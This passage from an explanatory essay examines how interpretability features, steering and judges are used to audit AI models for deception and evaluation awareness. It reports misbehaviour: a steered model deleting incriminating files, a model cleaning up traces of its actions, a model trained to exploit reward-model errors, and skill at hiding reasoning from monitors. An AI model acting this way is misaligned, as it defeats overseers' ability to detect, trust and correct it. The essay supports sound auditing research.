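Anthropic kept using features in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, it lists them alongside activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other and the model's output.

Anthropic again included a white-box assessment for Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the autoencoder came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers used gradient attribution to estimate which features most affected the model's behavior. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Selecting features by their estimated effect is better than selecting them by how much their activation rose.

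Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes the white-box analysis in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes evidence from inside the model more valuable.

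In the November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how far an internal state, such as evaluation awareness, influenced the model's actions. A score of 6 or more means that internal readouts connect the state to a concrete choice, but the readouts do not have to come from sparse autoencoder features. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 for evaluation awareness on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

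These figures come from cheema (2026), who argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 tried to measure this effect. Suppression tests whether the choice would have been different, whereas a judge who links a readout to a choice is interpreting a transcript.

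To treat 43% as the true share of transcripts, one would also need the judge's error rates:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For example, if the judge flagged 80% of real cases and 20% of the others, the true share would be 38%. If it flagged 35% of the others, the true share would be only 18%. These rates are invented, but they show how much the result can depend on the false-positive rate, which is hard to measure without known cases.

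Anthropic had seen only modest effects of evaluation awareness on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour, although it found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use.

### Steering as causal evidence

A label may accurately describe when a feature fires but not what steering with it does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering and concept detection on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took its concepts from the labels of public autoencoder features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by finetuning. For detection, the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept was among the best methods. Autoencoder features were not competitive at either task.

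Some of the failures came from choosing the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. They scored features on both properties and found that few scored high on both. After they removed features with low output scores, steering worked two to three times as well and became competitive with supervised methods.

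This is a good reply to *AxBench* for anyone who wants to steer a model, but it creates a problem for auditors. The feature that best detects deception in a transcript may not be the one that makes the model deceive. An auditor who suppresses a good detector and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the label is wrong or that the model was honest. Similarly, an output feature that makes the model lie when amplified may still be a poor detector of lies in ordinary use.

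An autoencoder's interpretability score does not reliably indicate how well its features steer a model. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025) compared 90 autoencoders from three language models and found a Kendall's rank correlation of only about 0.30 between interpretability and steering performance. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders is also the better one for steering about 65% of the time, against 50% for unrelated rankings.

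Steering can also change behaviour by damaging the model. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues amplified features linked to refusal in Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini. The model became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards, but it did worse on general benchmarks, even on harmless questions. Either the features also contributed to other abilities, or changing them this much disrupted the rest of the model.

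The same concern applies to Sonnet 4.5. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such behaviour. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have made it reason less well. The researchers excluded garbled answers, but a model can write fluently and still reason badly. Running ordinary reasoning tests at the same steering strength would help distinguish between these explanations.

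### "The deception feature was inactive"

Anthropic searched for features that changed during Sonnet 4.5's training and found none related to deception or secrecy. It described the experiments as "far from airtight" and did not treat the result as proof. A search for changes would also miss a feature that was equally active in both of the snapshots compared. It would be less cautious for an auditor to report that a model was not deceiving anyone because its deception feature was inactive.

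The auditor's claim needs several kinds of evidence:

- Sensitivity: the feature must fire on nearly all known cases in which this model deceives, including cases on the subject of the audit and cases without obvious words such as "secret" or "lie".
- Specificity: the feature must stay quiet when the model is honest, even if it is reading a spy novel or explaining what fraud is.
- Causal evidence: in cases where the model does deceive, setting the feature to zero should stop or change the deception, while suppressing comparable features should not. The model's other abilities should remain intact.

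Specificity matters even when the claim is that a feature did not fire, because it limits how low the threshold can be. In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, the auditor can count every firing of the feature or only the strong ones.

| | Any firing | Strong firings only |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Honest answers flagged | 1,980 | 20 |
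| Answers to review | 2,070 | 60 |
| Deceptive answers among the rest | 10 of 7,930 (0.13%) | 60 of 9,940 (0.60%) |

The high threshold makes the work manageable, and two thirds of the flagged answers are deceptive. But an answer labeled "inactive" still has a 0.60% chance of being deceptive, compared with 1% for a random answer. The low threshold gives much better evidence of honesty but requires reviewing 2,070 answers. An audit report should therefore state the threshold as well as the result.

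Establishing a feature's sensitivity also takes many known cases. If the feature fires on all of 59 independent examples of deception, the auditor can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 95%. Showing that it is at least 99%, with the same confidence, takes 299 examples without a miss. The examples must also resemble the deception that the auditor is worried about. Researchers can instruct a model to lie or train it to keep a secret, but a feature that fires on those lies may not fire on lies the model tells for other reasons.

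Evidence that a feature helps cause deception matters because future cases may differ from the tested ones. A feature that the model needs in order to deceive is more likely to work in unfamiliar cases than one that only responds to a common side effect of lying. If that side effect is a certain style of explanation, for example, the feature will fail when the style changes. High sensitivity would be enough without causal evidence if future deception were sure to resemble the tested cases.

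Steering usually provides evidence that a feature is sufficient to produce a behavior. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the secrecy feature, Sonnet produced a plan to lie, which shows that the feature's direction can be sufficient to produce deception. To infer honesty from the feature's inactivity, an auditor needs evidence that the feature is necessary for deception. If the model still deceives with the feature set to zero, it can deceive without the feature, so the feature's inactivity is weak evidence of honesty.

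Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the risks of using interpretability for safety. A deception feature that does not activate can easily produce such confidence, because the auditor has no suspicious text to read and no reason to check further. With good evidence that the feature is sensitive, the auditor could reasonably say that the model shows no sign of the kinds of deception the feature is known to detect reliably, which is a much narrower claim than that the model was not deceiving.

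### Using features to find leads

An auditor can avoid most of these requirements by using a feature only to decide what to investigate. Low specificity is then acceptable, because a false lead takes time to check but is not used in the conclusion. Low sensitivity still means missed leads, but the auditor does not treat an inactive feature as evidence that there is no problem.

In outline, Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview and the later Claude Opus 4.7 by preparing features for preset concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, then searching training transcripts for those with activations above the 99th percentile. Researchers grouped and read the results. With Mythos Preview, they found two explicit cases in which the model cleaned up traces of its actions. The transcripts are the evidence for these cases, and would remain evidence even if the feature were mislabelled. But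 such a high threshold is unsuitable for estimating how common a behaviour is. If the percentile comes from the same transcripts, only about 1% of them can exceed it for any one feature, however often the model misbehaves.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find a problem deliberately planted in a model. The researchers first taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model also began to exploit errors it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, which indicated that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

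Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. They used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. Auditors could trace a strange answer to a possible cause by looking up which features were active and reading other texts that activated them, including training documents about reward models. They could then confirm the idea by reading those documents and testing whether the model behaved as they described.

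The game shows that features can help people find a hidden objective, but not how much they helped. The three successful teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. A fair test of features would give two groups of teams the same model and data, but give only one group an autoencoder. The planted objective also came from a large set of documents that discussed it openly. An objective that arose by accident might not come from such documents, and auditors would then need to confirm any lead using only the model's behaviour.
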